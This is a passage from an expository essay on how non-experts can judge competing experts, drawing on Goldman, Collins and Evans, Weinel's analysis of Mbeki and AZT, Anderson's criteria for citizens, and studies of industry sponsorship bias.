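| The summary is trustworthy | 5.16 | 4.56 |
| I can evaluate whether the study is true | 3.52 | 3.11 |
| I can decide without further information | 3.14 | 2.92 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the last was not. Even the students who heard plain language rated their ability to evaluate the studies below the middle of the scale. Some students had first watched a four-and-a-half-minute video explaining the easiness effect and how to resist it, but this made no significant difference to their ratings.

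The Cologne researchers also reviewed earlier experiments by Scharrer's group. In one, easy texts kept their advantage even when their source was not credible. In another, warnings that fact-checkers disputed the content made readers more sceptical overall but did not remove the advantage. In a third, the advantage appeared only when the claim agreed with what readers already believed.

The largest of these studies, *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries* (Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues, 2023), got a contrary result. In it, 1,467 lay readers read four short research summaries that varied in how easy and how scientific they were. Easiness had no effect on how far readers trusted the text or its author, but a more scientific style increased their trust in both. The Cologne researchers suggest that their own result may differ because their cartoon format made the material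 look less complex and less scientific. It is therefore uncertain whether easy explanations generally make people trust a claim more. Jonas and colleagues measured trust in texts and authors, so their result does not count against the finding that easy explanations make people more confident in their own judgement.

None of these experiments varied how confidently a person spoke, so they are only indirectly relevant to Goldman's smooth debater. They are more directly relevant to the clarity of an argument's structure, a criterion that Kutrovátz did accept. A clear argument is easier to check for faults, but readers may also be more likely to trust it without checking. A scientific style seems to carry a similar risk, and a writer can imitate either without knowing much about the subject.

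### Experts with good coaches

Guerrero's main objection to indirect justification is that experts can prepare for it. He writes that a good coach would train an expert to answer every objection confidently, even if the expert had no real answer. Lawyers prepare witnesses in much the same way. Guerrero treats fluency and the pattern of rebuttals as parts of one criterion, although Goldman trusted fluency much less. The objection applies to both, because a novice who cannot judge the content of a rebuttal may count an empty one as a success.

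Neil Levy goes further in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024). He doubts that novices can use any of Goldman's criteria to settle such disputes, and he expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts "every single time" unless the experts are skilled debaters too. In his view, a good performance shows only that someone is familiar with the issue and good at rhetoric. He thinks disputes over climate change persist partly because both sides seem to have good arguments and replies.

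One reply is that faults can still count against an expert even if polish does not count in her favour. Suppose that 10% of experts who are right commit a fault that laypeople can see, compared with 30% of those who are wrong. If an expert starts with a 50% chance of being right, a visible fault lowers that chance to 25%, while an argument without one raises it only to about 56%. If coaching halved the rate among experts who are wrong to 15%, a visible fault would still lower the chance to 40%, but an argument without one would raise it only to about 51%.

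This reply works only as long as experts who are wrong commit more visible faults than those who are right. If industry spokespeople all had coaches and university scientists had none, the scientists might lose their tempers or wander off the question more often, and a visible fault could become a sign that the speaker was right.

But whatever these percentages are, a circular argument gives no support to its conclusion, whoever makes it. Coaching can make the fault weaker evidence about the speaker's competence, but it cannot make the argument any better. The councillors can therefore ignore Ames's circular argument without deciding whether he is a good engineer. If it was his only argument, he has given them no reason to keep allowing lorries on the bridge.

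They can also compare each reply with the objection it is supposed to answer. This would catch a coached witness who changes the subject, but not one who answers the objection falsely in convincing technical language. Some bad conduct becomes visible only over time. Guerrero lists misrepresenting opponents and repeating a publicly refuted claim without responding to the refutation. Coaching for a single hearing cannot remove evidence of such habits from the public record, but somebody has to find the earlier statements and compare them.

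In the long disputes Levy is concerned with, both sides may have had enough practice to avoid any fault an outsider could see. If Ames had argued as carefully as Boyd, the councillors would have had to look beyond the arguments, perhaps to where each engineer had trained and what other engineers thought of their work.

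## Judging an expert's credentials and place in science

The councillors could look up Ames's and Boyd's qualifications. Universities and licensing boards have already examined engineers on their subject, so the councillors need only know which of these bodies test people properly rather than selling diplomas to anyone.

A certificate is useful only if the examiners tested the right skills, the holder has kept them up, and the question falls within the subject examined. The bioethicist Jamie Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, gives the example of a climate scientist who is right that people are warming the planet but supports a policy that, according to policy experts, would not work. Her training gives her authority on the warming but not on the policy.

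Watson was defending certification against Alberto Giubilini, Rachel Gur-Arie and Euzebiusz Jamrozik. They argue that degrees, licences and peer review are not enough to give someone expert authority on matters that affect the public, because the public must also trust that person. Watson replies that someone with a better view of an object is better placed to describe it, even if nobody believes her. This seems right about what makes someone an authority, but it does not help a layperson recognise one. Watson accepts that people who do not know their neighbour is a doctor will not treat his remarks at a barbecue as medical advice. They could learn this from his credentials.

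### Brewer's two difficulties

Brewer preferred to judge experts by their credentials, in which he included scientific reputation. The case for doing so rests largely on the weakness of the other three methods he considered. Jurors can rarely follow a technical argument well enough to judge it, and lawyers can hire witnesses for their demeanour. Credentials at least reflect a judgement by people who knew the subject.

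*Knowing with Experts* reports two difficulties that Brewer acknowledged. The first is a regress. Suppose Ames has a doctorate from Delft and Boyd has one from Zurich. To rank the two degrees, the councillors would have to ask someone who knows both departments, perhaps a professor of engineering. They would then need a reason to trust the professor's ranking, and they could get one only by asking someone else.

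The regress is less of a problem when the difference is large. If Ames had no qualification, the councillors could find that out from a public register without asking anyone how good Delft is. Credentials therefore seem to work better for excluding people who lack basic competence than for ranking those who have it.

Brewer's second difficulty is that rival experts often have equally good credentials. This is especially likely in court, because a lawyer has little reason to call an unqualified witness when the other side has a qualified one. Lawyers have therefore already screened out most of the witnesses whom jurors could have ruled out by their credentials. A patient choosing among everyone who offers to treat her back will probably learn more from checking licences than a juror will from comparing two CVs.

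### Why Collins and Evans put experience first

Thomas and Buckmaster explain that Harry Collins and Robert Evans, in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), treat expertise as a real ability that people acquire by spending time among those who already have it. Much of this ability is tacit, meaning that people who have it cannot fully write it down. People can therefore have expertise without a certificate.

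Their standard example comes from the sociologist Brian Wynne, who studied sheep farmers in Cumbria after fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident reached their hills. The farmers knew a lot about sheep and that land, which was relevant to decisions about contaminated flocks, but government scientists could dismiss them because they had no scientific qualifications.

Collins and Evans also distinguish levels of knowledge about a science. Someone with "beer-mat knowledge" can answer a quiz question. Popular understanding, which comes from the media and popular books, lets people draw simple inferences, such as that antibiotics will not cure influenza because it is viral. Primary source knowledge comes from reading research papers. Thomas and Buckmaster report that it can mislead readers, because papers are so hard to read that getting through them feels like mastering the subject. Two further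 levels require long contact with specialists. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss the work fluently without being able to do it, and contributory expertise is the ability to do it.

Collins and Evans describe five kinds of meta-expertise, the ability to judge experts. Three require some technical knowledge, such as the kind a peer reviewer uses, and two do not. Ubiquitous discrimination is the ordinary social judgement that people use on politicians and salespeople. Local discrimination comes from living or working close to the experts. For example, people near the Sellafield nuclear plant in Cumbria had heard years of official statements about contamination and had learned to be wary of them.

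Collins and Evans then compare three criteria outsiders can use. They rank credentials last because these exclude people like the farmers and whole fields that issue no certificates. Track records are somewhat better, but people new to a debate have none. They rank experience first, although they add in the notes of *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* that it does not guarantee competence.

Kutrovátz objects that Collins and Evans do not explain how a non-expert could measure somebody's experience. A layperson would probably look at job titles, years in post or a list of publications, and most of these are also credentials. Collins and Evans also disagree with Brewer less than the two rankings suggest. Brewer was considering jurors who have to choose between certified scientists, whereas Collins and Evans were worried about excluding capable people who lack a certificate.

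### Astrology, the moon landings and cold fusion

Collins and Evans did not rely on any of these three criteria in their claims about astrology, the moon landings and cold fusion. They wrote that people can instead ask whether the person making a claim behaves like a scientist, belongs to scientists' social networks and has too much political or financial interest in the claim.

Most people in Western societies know that astrologers do not work alongside astronomers or publish with them. They can't examine the footage of the moon landings for signs of fraud, but they can see how hard it would be to keep such a large conspiracy secret. The Soviet Union also had a strong motive to expose a fake but did not do so.

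Cold fusion is a harder case for anyone who relies on credentials. In 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a simple laboratory cell at about room temperature. Fleischmann was a Fellow of the Royal Society, so a layperson judging by credentials had good reason to believe him. Other laboratories failed to confirm the result, and most physicists lost interest. Collins and Evans thought people who followed the news could tell that the claim no longer belonged to mainstream science.

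Kutrovátz's objection that such judgements also take knowledge of how science works is stronger for cold fusion than for the moon landings. The argument about the moon landings depends mainly on how governments and secrets work, and Kutrovátz himself thought people understood politics better than science. With cold fusion, someone who did not know that scientists often stop replying to a claim once they have rejected it might think the scientists had no answer to Fleischmann, or that somebody had silenced them.

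### Thabo Mbeki and AZT

The South African president Thabo Mbeki made a similar mistake about the drug AZT, with much worse consequences. A clinical trial published in 1994 showed that AZT greatly reduced the risk of a pregnant woman passing HIV to her baby, and later trials confirmed that it worked. The sociologist Martin Weinel (2008) writes in *Counterfeit Scientific Controversies in Science Policy Contexts* that South Africa was about to start pilot programmes in every province when the government shelved them in late 1998 because of their cost.

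On 28 October 1999 Mbeki gave a different reason, telling the second chamber of parliament that a large scientific literature described AZT as a danger to health (*Address of President Mbeki, at the National Council of Provinces*, 1999). He asked the health minister to investigate and urged members to read the literature on the internet.

The drug's maker, Glaxo Wellcome, replied that Mbeki had been misinformed, the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian reported. Its medical director in South Africa also pointed out that the country's own Medicines Control Council had approved AZT. A sceptic could discount the company's reply because it sold the drug, but the approval worked much like a credential, since a body able to assess the drug had already done so.

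Mbeki was right that scientists had found AZT to be toxic. Influential studies had reported severe side effects, including bone marrow failure, according to a teaching case by INGSA (2017), an international network on science advice to governments. Some of the dissenters had excellent credentials. Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at Berkeley and a member of the US National Academy of Sciences, denied that HIV caused AIDS. He blamed the American and European epidemic partly on recreational drugs and partly on AZT.

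Weinel traced Mbeki's interest in the subject to a draft book by Anthony Brink, a lawyer who described himself as a self-taught expert on AZT. The book consisted mostly of quotations from scientific papers on the drug's toxicity, with Brink's own commentary. Brink told Weinel that he had covered only the risks and not tried to give a balanced picture. A reader could have checked every quotation, found it accurate and still not known whether pregnant women should take the drug, because that also depends on the benefits. None of the papers Brink cited concluded that the risks of using AZT to protect babies outweighed the benefits. After an intensive search, Weinel found only one peer-reviewed paper that reached that conclusion, and it came out in November 1999, after Mbeki's speech.

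Mbeki later told a panel of scientists that he had "ploughed through lots and lots of documentation" with dictionaries around him, and had telephoned the health minister to ask what words meant. Weinel (2009), in *Thabo Mbeki, HIV/AIDS and bogus scientific controversies*, argues that Mbeki's main problem was that he could not tell which papers researchers believed. Understanding the papers was a lesser problem, since a well-written abstract can give even a newcomer a rough idea of the content. Scientists learn which papers to believe largely at conferences and in conversation, and they also consider a laboratory's standing and the authors' reputations. In Collins and Evans's terms, Mbeki had at most primary source knowledge.

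Weinel thinks that if Mbeki had asked specialists, he would have learned that the great majority believed the benefits of antiretroviral drugs in protecting babies far outweighed the risks. He would also have learned that they gave little credence to the dissidents, some of whom had hardly any direct expertise in HIV or the drugs. The advisory panel that Mbeki set up in 2000 gave a very different impression. One South African scientist told Weinel that about 16 of its 33 members were dissidents, nearly all there were, while the other members were a small sample of scientists from around the world.

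Some of this was available in print. INGSA describes a 1994 investigation by the journal *Science* that reviewed the literature and interviewed experts on both sides. It concluded that Duesberg had raised "provocative" questions but that the weight of evidence suggested HIV did cause AIDS. The investigation did not directly settle whether AZT was safe in pregnancy, but it would have given readers reason to be wary of many of the people arguing against the drug. Mbeki's reading could have helped him more if he had looked for assessments of the dispute as well as arguments from its participants.

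The dispute lasted until the courts forced the government to provide treatment. Weinel cites an estimate that the delay led to about 35,000 avoidable HIV infections among babies between 2000 and 2005.

### Telling a live controversy from a dead one

Weinel proposed four tests to help governments decide whether a public controversy reflects real disagreement among experts. If a controversy fails any of them, he calls it counterfeit and thinks policymakers should ignore it. He introduced the tests with the example of an imaginary man who wakes up believing that kiwi fruit causes lung cancer and sends out a press release.

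| Test | What to ask | A case that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity with science | Is the claim an attempt to fit in with existing science as far as possible? | A book chapter blaming HIV on aliens, the Illuminati and the CIA |
| Expertise | Does the person who started the dispute have relevant training, experience or long contact with specialists? | Mbeki on AZT |
| Constitutive work | Has anyone done research or systematic observation that supports the claim? | Andrew Wakefield's suggestion that the MMR vaccine might cause autism |
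| Explicit argument | Are experts in the field still arguing about it? | Joseph Weber's claims for his gravitational wave detectors |

Wakefield was a gastroenterologist, and Weinel accepts that he knew enough to comment. But his 1998 paper described only 12 children, and he and his co-authors wrote in it that they had not proved a link with the vaccine. Wakefield still raised doubts about the vaccine's safety at a press conference. Someone who compared his public statements with the paper could have noticed the discrepancy without knowing much about vaccines.

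Weber's case is harder for an outsider to judge. He was a pioneer in the search for gravitational waves, and in the early 1990s he lobbied the US Congress not to fund LIGO, a much more expensive kind of detector. Physicists had already rejected his claims in the 1980s, but mostly in conference discussions that were never published. The published record included Weber's calculations, a journal article reporting signals from an exploding star, and a 1992 refutation. A congressional aide with all these papers would have seen what looked like an open debate. Weinel says that the refutation was really for Congress, because physicists already knew that Weber was wrong.

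It is odd that Weinel fails the AZT controversy because Mbeki lacked expertise, since a journalist with no training could draw attention to a real scientific dispute. Weinel answers that Mbeki went beyond reporting researchers' warnings and relied on his own reading to decide that they mattered. Even so, the fourth test seems to fit the case better. Specialists had stopped arguing with the dissenters by the late 1990s, regardless of who brought the matter to parliament.

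The fourth test requires information from inside the field, but it need not restart Brewer's regress, because whether experts are discussing the dissenters' arguments is an easier question than whether those arguments are good. An expert who strongly favours AZT may be a poor judge of the arguments but still be able to report whether anyone discussed them at the last conference. The layperson can also ask several people or look for a recent literature review.

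Weinel accepts that a claim that fails the tests may still be true, because the experts may have been wrong to reject it, but he argues that governments have to act on what specialists believe at the time. He also did not design the tests to show who is right in a genuine controversy. The dispute between Edmunds and Gupta in September 2020 would probably have passed all four tests, since both were epidemiologists, both could cite research and their colleagues were still arguing. Johnson could have learned from the tests that he should take the disagreement seriously, but not whom to believe.

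### Anderson's criteria for citizens

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, set out a fuller procedure that she thought ordinary citizens could follow. It begins with a ranking of people by their expertise in a particular field, from lowest to highest:

1. Laypeople.
2. People with a general science degree, or a professional qualification in a distant applied science.
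3. Scientists with a doctorate in another field.
4. Scientists from another field who have a relevant skill, such as a statistician checking the statistics.
5. Scientists with a doctorate in the field.
6. Scientists who regularly publish research in the field.
7. Scientists whose findings other experts in the field widely recognise and use.
8. Leaders of the field, such as those who have won its major prizes.

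On a highly technical subject such as climate science, Anderson does not count a general science degree or a doctorate in another field as expertise. Her ranking also partly resolves Brewer's difficulties. Two witnesses with equal doctorates may differ in how often they publish, how often other scientists cite them and what grants they have won. A layperson can look these things up without asking another expert to rank the witnesses, although the numbers still reflect other experts' judgements.

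The second criterion is honesty. Anderson tells citizens to look for conflicts of interest and for a history of plagiarism, invented data or misleading statements. It also counts against scientists if they keep misrepresenting their opponents or citing research that does not support their claims.

The third is epistemic responsibility, which mainly concerns whether experts expose their work to criticism and respond to it. Irresponsible experts avoid peer review, refuse without good reason to share their data, or habitually announce findings to the press before their colleagues have seen them. They may also ignore objections. In one of Anderson's examples, someone who denies evolution says that there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading to modern whales, and the denier repeats the claim. If the denier had replied that two of the animals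 were reptiles, a layperson might not know whether this was true, but would recognise it as an answer. Anderson also counts it against experts if they promote crackpot theories in other fields, such as the theory that HIV does not cause AIDS.

The last criterion is whether trustworthy experts agree. Citizens can look for surveys of experts, reviews of the literature and reports by bodies such as the US National Academy of Sciences. Anderson advises them to suspend judgement until there is a consensus and then to accept it, even if a few scientists still dissent.

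Duesberg's case shows why the ranking is not enough by itself. He was known for his work on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and he belonged to the National Academy, a clear sign of eminence. A layperson might have ranked him near the top or, treating AIDS research as a separate field, only fourth. But checking for agreement among experts would have given the same result either way.

Anderson claims that anyone with a high school education and access to the Web can easily apply her criteria to global warming. She concedes that some kinds of dishonesty are hard for laypeople to detect, and says they should count a theory as crackpot only if the public already knows it has no support. When she wrote, American public opinion on global warming still lagged well behind the scientific consensus. She blamed this on misleading media coverage, the separation of people with different opinions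 and the influence of cultural loyalties on what people believe, rather than on the difficulty of the criteria. Mbeki, however, had a master's degree in economics and used the Web, and he found the dissenters before he found the consensus.

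## Counting agreement among experts, and allowing for shared sources and interests

Anderson's advice to accept a consensus assumes that agreement among many experts is better evidence than one expert's opinion. It usually is, because experts who form their opinions separately are unlikely to all make the same mistake. But if the others adopted their opinion from one expert, they will also repeat any mistake she made.

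Goldman gave the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Similarly, someone who hears a story from four people has no more reason to believe it than someone who hears it from one, if all four are repeating the same rumour without checking it.

Repeated opinions can add no evidence even when the people repeating them are more reliable than those who spread rumours. If a guru is right nine times out of ten, followers who always agree with him are too. Goldman used this point against a model by Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner, which gives some weight to everyone whose opinion is better than a random guess. A layperson who followed their model would count the guru's opinion again for each of his followers.

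### Goldman's derivation

Suppose that Boyd, the engineer who wants to ban lorries from the old bridge, has a colleague called Carr who agrees with him. Let H be the claim that the bridge is unsafe for lorries. The strength of Boyd's opinion as evidence for H is a likelihood ratio:

P(Boyd says H | H) ÷ P(Boyd says H | not H)

The vertical bar means "given that". If Boyd has a 0.8 probability of saying H when H is true and a 0.2 probability of saying it when H is false, the ratio is 4. A councillor who started with even odds should think H is 80% likely after hearing Boyd say H.

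When Carr agrees, the councillor needs the ratio for both engineers:

P(Boyd and Carr say H | H) ÷ P(Boyd and Carr say H | not H)

The probability that both say H is the probability that Boyd says it, multiplied by the probability that Carr says it given that Boyd has. The ratio therefore splits into two factors:

- Boyd's factor: P(Boyd says H | H) ÷ P(Boyd says H | not H)
- Carr's factor: P(Carr says H | Boyd says H, and H is true) ÷ P(Carr says H | Boyd says H, and H is false)

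Boyd's factor is the ratio the councillor already had, so Carr's opinion only multiplies that ratio by her own factor. If Carr repeats everything Boyd says, then once Boyd has said H, she will say it with probability 1 whether H is true or false. Her factor is then 1, and the ratio for both engineers is the same as for Boyd alone.

Carr's agreement can be worthless even if she does not always follow Boyd. Suppose she backs him 40% of the time, depending on her mood, whatever the state of the bridge. Her factor is 0.4 ÷ 0.4, which is also 1. Goldman called someone like this a "non-discriminating reflector". The table shows how much different kinds of agreement add to Boyd's opinion.

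| Who agrees with Boyd | Chance of agreeing if H is true | Chance of agreeing if H is false | Added factor | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | – | – | 80% |
| Carr, with no influence from Boyd | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 94% |
| Carr, with some influence from Boyd | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 86% |
| Carr, depending on her mood | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 80% |
| Ten assistants who always repeat him | 1 | 1 | 1 | 80% |

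Because Boyd influences Carr, she would often agree with him even if he were wrong, so her agreement is weaker evidence that he is right.

The 94% figure requires conditional independence, meaning that nothing links the two opinions except the truth of the matter. Goldman credits the philosopher Richard Jeffrey with pointing out that ordinary independence would be the wrong requirement. Two competent engineers who have never met will often agree because they are looking at the same bridge. With the figures above, Carr says H half the time overall, but 68% of the time when Boyd has said it.

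The derivation also explains why the larger side in a dispute can have the weaker case. Suppose Boyd and his ten assistants say the bridge is unsafe, while two engineers who inspected it separately, each as reliable as Boyd, say it is safe. Boyd's side outnumbers the other eleven to two, but its testimony multiplies the odds that the bridge is unsafe by only 4, while the two engineers' testimony multiplies the odds that it is safe by 16. The odds are then 4 to 1 that the bridge is safe.

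Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, Goldman would not advise a novice to side with them, because he assumed that creationists depend more on their opinion leaders than the scientists do. He concluded that when experts split fairly evenly, a novice will often have no good reason to decide by how many are on each side.

### Two ways to be partly independent

Goldman described two ways a second expert's agreement can add evidence. One is to use separate evidence, as Carr would if she measured the cracks herself. The other is to examine the first expert's reasons critically. Carr might read Boyd's report, ask whether the marks could be scratches in the paint, and agree with him only after ruling that out. In both cases she could have caught an error Boyd missed.

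Laypeople can often find out whether two experts used separate evidence. A councillor can ask Carr whether she visited the bridge, and someone comparing two scientific papers can check whether they share authors or data. It is harder to tell whether an expert has scrutinised a claim critically, because one who has checked every step may say the same thing as one who has read only the summary. Published criticism is one clue. If Carr had publicly doubted Boyd's earlier work and then came to agree with him about the bridge, her agreement would probably be stronger evidence than a loyal ally's.

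In *Belief Dependence*, Zach Barnett proposes asking whether, before hearing the experts, one should have expected them to agree. He argues that if their agreement was certain in advance, their shared opinion is worth no more than the opinion of one of them alone. Laypeople can sometimes apply this test without knowing the subject. For example, the councillors might know that Carr works for Boyd and has never contradicted him in public. But agreement that nobody could have predicted may also be worthless, as it is when Carr's support for Boyd depends on her mood.

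Iskra Fileva, in *What Do Experts Know?*, recommends looking at how experts came to agree. She thinks laypeople should be wary if some experts say that others have silenced them, or if the same two or three people always speak for the field. The first sign is easy to fake. Levy notes that people who reject the consensus on climate change regularly accuse climate scientists of groupthink, so such a complaint is weak evidence unless something else supports it.

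Goldman thought a layperson without any such information could reasonably presume that scientists are partly independent, because one can expect them to criticise one another. He would not presume full independence. The philosopher John Pollock had suggested treating one expert's opinion as irrelevant to another's unless there was evidence of a link. Goldman replied that people in the same field very often share an influence, such as a third expert, even if they have never influenced each other.

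### Levy's objection about healthy science

Levy accepts that independence matters but doubts that laypeople can judge it. Scientists depend on one another even when science is working well, and not only in large teams like Hardwig's physicists. A biologist with no special knowledge of evolutionary theory will lose confidence in a hypothesis that seems to conflict with it. She may also ignore a line of research because others in her field have given up on it.

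Such reliance can be excessive, but Levy argues that only someone with detailed knowledge of a field can tell when. Computational linguists and glaciologists probably defer to their colleagues in different ways. An outsider can learn that neuroscientists should listen to the physicists who improve brain scanners, but not how much weight the physicists' advice deserves. Levy adds that laypeople often think scientists should rarely defer to one another, so they could mistake normal practice for a fault.

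The best reply uses the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's distinction between complete and partial dependence, which Alves and Posselt explain in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*. A belief depends completely on a source if it rests on nothing else, and partially if it also rests on other grounds. Lackey argues that a second opinion can still add support when it depends only partially on the same source as the first. Suppose two experts separately read a new book in their field and accept its conclusion. Both rely on the book, but each has also used her own expertise to assess it, so a layperson has more reason to believe the conclusion after hearing from both experts than after hearing from only one.

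If Lackey is right, a layperson can give a consensus some extra weight without knowing how much experts in that field should rely on one another. Good reason to think that the experts are doing more than copying one another is enough. Levy's biologist, for instance, relies on other people's theories but still runs her own experiments.

The reply does not show how much extra weight a consensus deserves. Suppose everyone in a field relies on one data set, which points to the right answer 90% of the time, and each expert reads it correctly seven times out of eight. Starting from even odds, one expert's opinion makes a claim 80% likely, as Boyd's did. A second expert who agrees raises this to 88%, but even a thousand experts could not raise it above 90%, because they would probably all be wrong if the data were wrong. A layperson who treated the thousand experts as independent would be almost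 certain of the claim.

Levy is therefore right that outsiders will struggle to quantify a consensus. One of his reviewers suggested a rougher test: looking for experts with long-standing links to earlier generations through their training and citations. Levy agrees that this separates real experts from cranks, but not from sophisticated imitators, who can recruit people with good credentials and blame gatekeeping for their small numbers.

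Laypeople can at least consider whether the charge of groupthink applies to both sides. If a few dissenters trained together and mostly cite one another, their agreement should count for less too. The charge may also reduce confidence in the consensus without giving a reason to believe the dissenters.

### Interests as a common cause of error

Experts who share an interest in a particular answer can also make the same mistake without copying one another. Goldman thought that a novice with nothing else to go on should trust an unbiased expert over a clearly biased rival. A biased expert may sincerely believe what she says. For example, someone who regularly testifies for the defence in a certain kind of lawsuit needs to give strong testimony each time to keep getting hired, and this could affect her beliefs.

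Goldman's evidence came from a study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues (1999) of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Conclusions were unfavourable in 38% of the analyses paid for by non-profit organisations, but in only 5% of those paid for by drug companies. This does not prove that the money changed anyone's conclusions, since companies may prefer to pay for studies of drugs they expect to do well.

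Later research has found the same pattern in much larger samples. Xie and Zhou (2022), in *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis*, examined 8,192 studies of how much treatments cost for each extra year of life in good health. Among treatments that worked better but cost more, this figure was 33% lower in industry-sponsored studies, after adjusting for the disease and the study's design. *Sponsorship bias in oncology cost effectiveness analysis* (2023) covered 1,537 cancer studies and found that the odds of a study putting the figure below $50,000 were almost twice as high if industry had sponsored it.

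Xie and Zhou found a significant difference in studies based on economic models, but not in those based on a single clinical trial. Modellers have to choose figures from many sources and project them years ahead, which gives them more room to favour a sponsor. A layperson might therefore worry more about a sponsor when the researchers had many choices to make.

Medical trials in general show a smaller effect. In 2017, Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined the findings of earlier papers in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. The review found that industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reached favourable conclusions 34% more often than other studies. Standard checks for bias did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did at least as well as others on most of these checks, but their conclusions matched their results less often.

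The effect can be much larger elsewhere. Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues (2026), in *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?*, reviewed 500 studies of how eating meat affects health. They classified each study's conclusion before checking its links to industry.

| Who paid for the study | Number of studies | Favourable to meat | Mixed or neutral | Unfavourable |
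|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meat industry | 63 | 47 | 15 | 1 |
| Other funders, or no outside funding | 367 | 38 | 104 | 225 |
| Unclear | 70 | 20 | 14 | 36 |

The odds of a favourable conclusion were 16 times as high for studies with industry ties as for those without, after adjusting for study design and a quality score. Industry ties included authors' affiliations and declared conflicts as well as funding.

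A recent review, *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Guimarães, Santos and colleagues, 2026), found no significant link between funding and results in 178 trials of hand surgery and related treatments, but it may have been too small to confirm one. Only 32 of the trials had industry funding. The main result was favourable in 47% of industry-funded trials and 37% of unfunded ones, a gap about the same size as the one Cochrane found for results on whether treatments worked.

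### What a layperson should do with a conflict of interest

A layperson has reason to give a sponsored study less weight, but need not ignore it. How informative the study is depends on the direction of its result. Suppose, using invented figures, that sponsored studies favour a drug 98% of the time when it works and 80% of the time when it does not. A favourable study would raise a 50% chance that the drug works only to 55%, because sponsored studies usually favour the drug even when it does not work. An unfavourable study would lower that chance to 9%.

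Several studies with the same sponsor may share a bias, so a layperson should not count them as independent. Combining them in a review does not necessarily remove the bias. *Does type of funding affect reporting in network meta-analysis?* looked at reviews that combine many trials to compare several treatments. Among those that drug companies had paid for, 92% recommended the company's own drug, alone or with another company's. This weakens Anderson's advice to consult literature reviews, unless the reader also checks who paid for them.

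Goldman thought experts' interests were often among the easier things for a novice to discover, but published declarations can be incomplete. Of the 63 studies in which Teimouri's team found meat industry funding, 30 did not declare a conflict of interest. The money usually came from trade bodies such as the American Beef Checkoff, so a reader looking for the name of a meat company would have missed it. According to ecancer's *Financial disclosure lacking in publication of clinical trials*, researchers compared cancer-trial authors' disclosures with a US government database of industry payments and found that, in some journals, the authors had left out almost half of the money.

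Levy raises the further difficulty that both sides in a dispute usually have interests. Climate sceptics may take money from industry, but many scientists depend on grants for their salaries and also want prestige. A common answer is that a scientist who overturned the climate consensus would become famous. Levy replies that overturning it would probably take years of work and help from other laboratories, which would be hard to get if funders and colleagues thought the idea was wrong.

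Levy does not think that climate scientists face the same distorting pressures as industry-backed sceptics, but he argues that a novice who is unsure whom to trust cannot easily tell the difference. It may help to ask whether an expert's funding depends on reaching a particular answer. A meat producers' association has an obvious reason to prefer one conclusion about meat, whereas a public research agency may not. This is only a rough guide, because an agency can also favour particular theories.

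### Biases shared by a whole field

Friedberg's team could detect a funding effect because some of the studies had funders other than drug companies. If drug companies had paid for every study of cancer drugs, the team would have had the 5% figure but nothing to compare it with, and an outsider could not have told whether the companies were influencing the research or the drugs were good value. Researchers have made hundreds of similar comparisons since the mid-1990s, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, which notes that most reports of clinical trials declare who paid for them.

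A shared bias also undermines the other checks a layperson might use. Colleagues may agree with an expert because they have the same bias. These colleagues also train new members of the field, award the degrees and review the papers, so credentials and publications may reflect the bias too. Goldman considered a shared bias more serious than one person's financial interest, partly for these reasons and partly because novices find it harder to see.

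He gave two ways it might arise. A field may exclude people with certain viewpoints, and so fail to collect some kinds of evidence or to see why that evidence matters. Its members may also habitually exaggerate the strength of their findings to outsiders, because they compete with neighbouring fields for money and recognition. Even researchers with no financial interest in any particular result could share an interest in making the whole field look successful.

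Funders can also affect which questions researchers study. *Scientific autonomy in the structural bubble* argues that researchers are less likely to start projects that do not match the priorities of their main funders. Every published study might then be honest and accurate, and the experts might agree about all of them, even though studies that would have changed their minds were never done. A layperson cannot detect this gap from funding statements, which cover only the research that was carried out.

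Experts in neighbouring fields can more easily notice a shared bias. But as Goldman pointed out, they may be competing for the same money, and a novice will find it hard to judge whether their criticism is fair. Asking more experts may not settle the matter. A bridge that stays up or a patient who recovers is better evidence in one respect, because people outside the field can see the result for themselves.

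## Track records and results anyone can see

An expert's track record is a list of her past answers, scored against results that became known later. Novices don't know enough about the subject to tell which answers were right, which is why they need an expert.

Goldman's solution relied on statements that non-experts can't check when an expert makes them but can check later, such as the prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe. If an astronomer keeps making such predictions and they keep coming true, people who know no astronomy can infer that she has information and methods they lack, even if they don't know what these are.

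Non-experts can usually judge a repair sooner. Hardwig could not check whether his carburettor needed rebuilding, but once a mechanic had rebuilt it, he could drive the car to see whether it still stalled. Goldman made the same point about air-conditioning systems and patients, though a patient's recovery counts only if it is faster than it would have been without treatment.

This condition is easy to meet with a car, which rarely repairs itself, but harder with a patient. Suppose 80% of people with a certain kind of back pain recover within six weeks whatever they do. A healer whose patients recover 80% of the time has shown no skill, though each patient who recovers may be sure the treatment worked. A layperson can't tell this without figures for untreated patients, and will probably have to rely on researchers to collect them.

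### Questions with many possible answers

A correct answer is stronger evidence of expertise when there were many ways to be wrong. Goldman pointed out that a doctor who prescribes a drug chooses among tens of thousands, so she is unlikely to find one that works by guessing. The engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon had to choose among unlimited possible sequences of steps.

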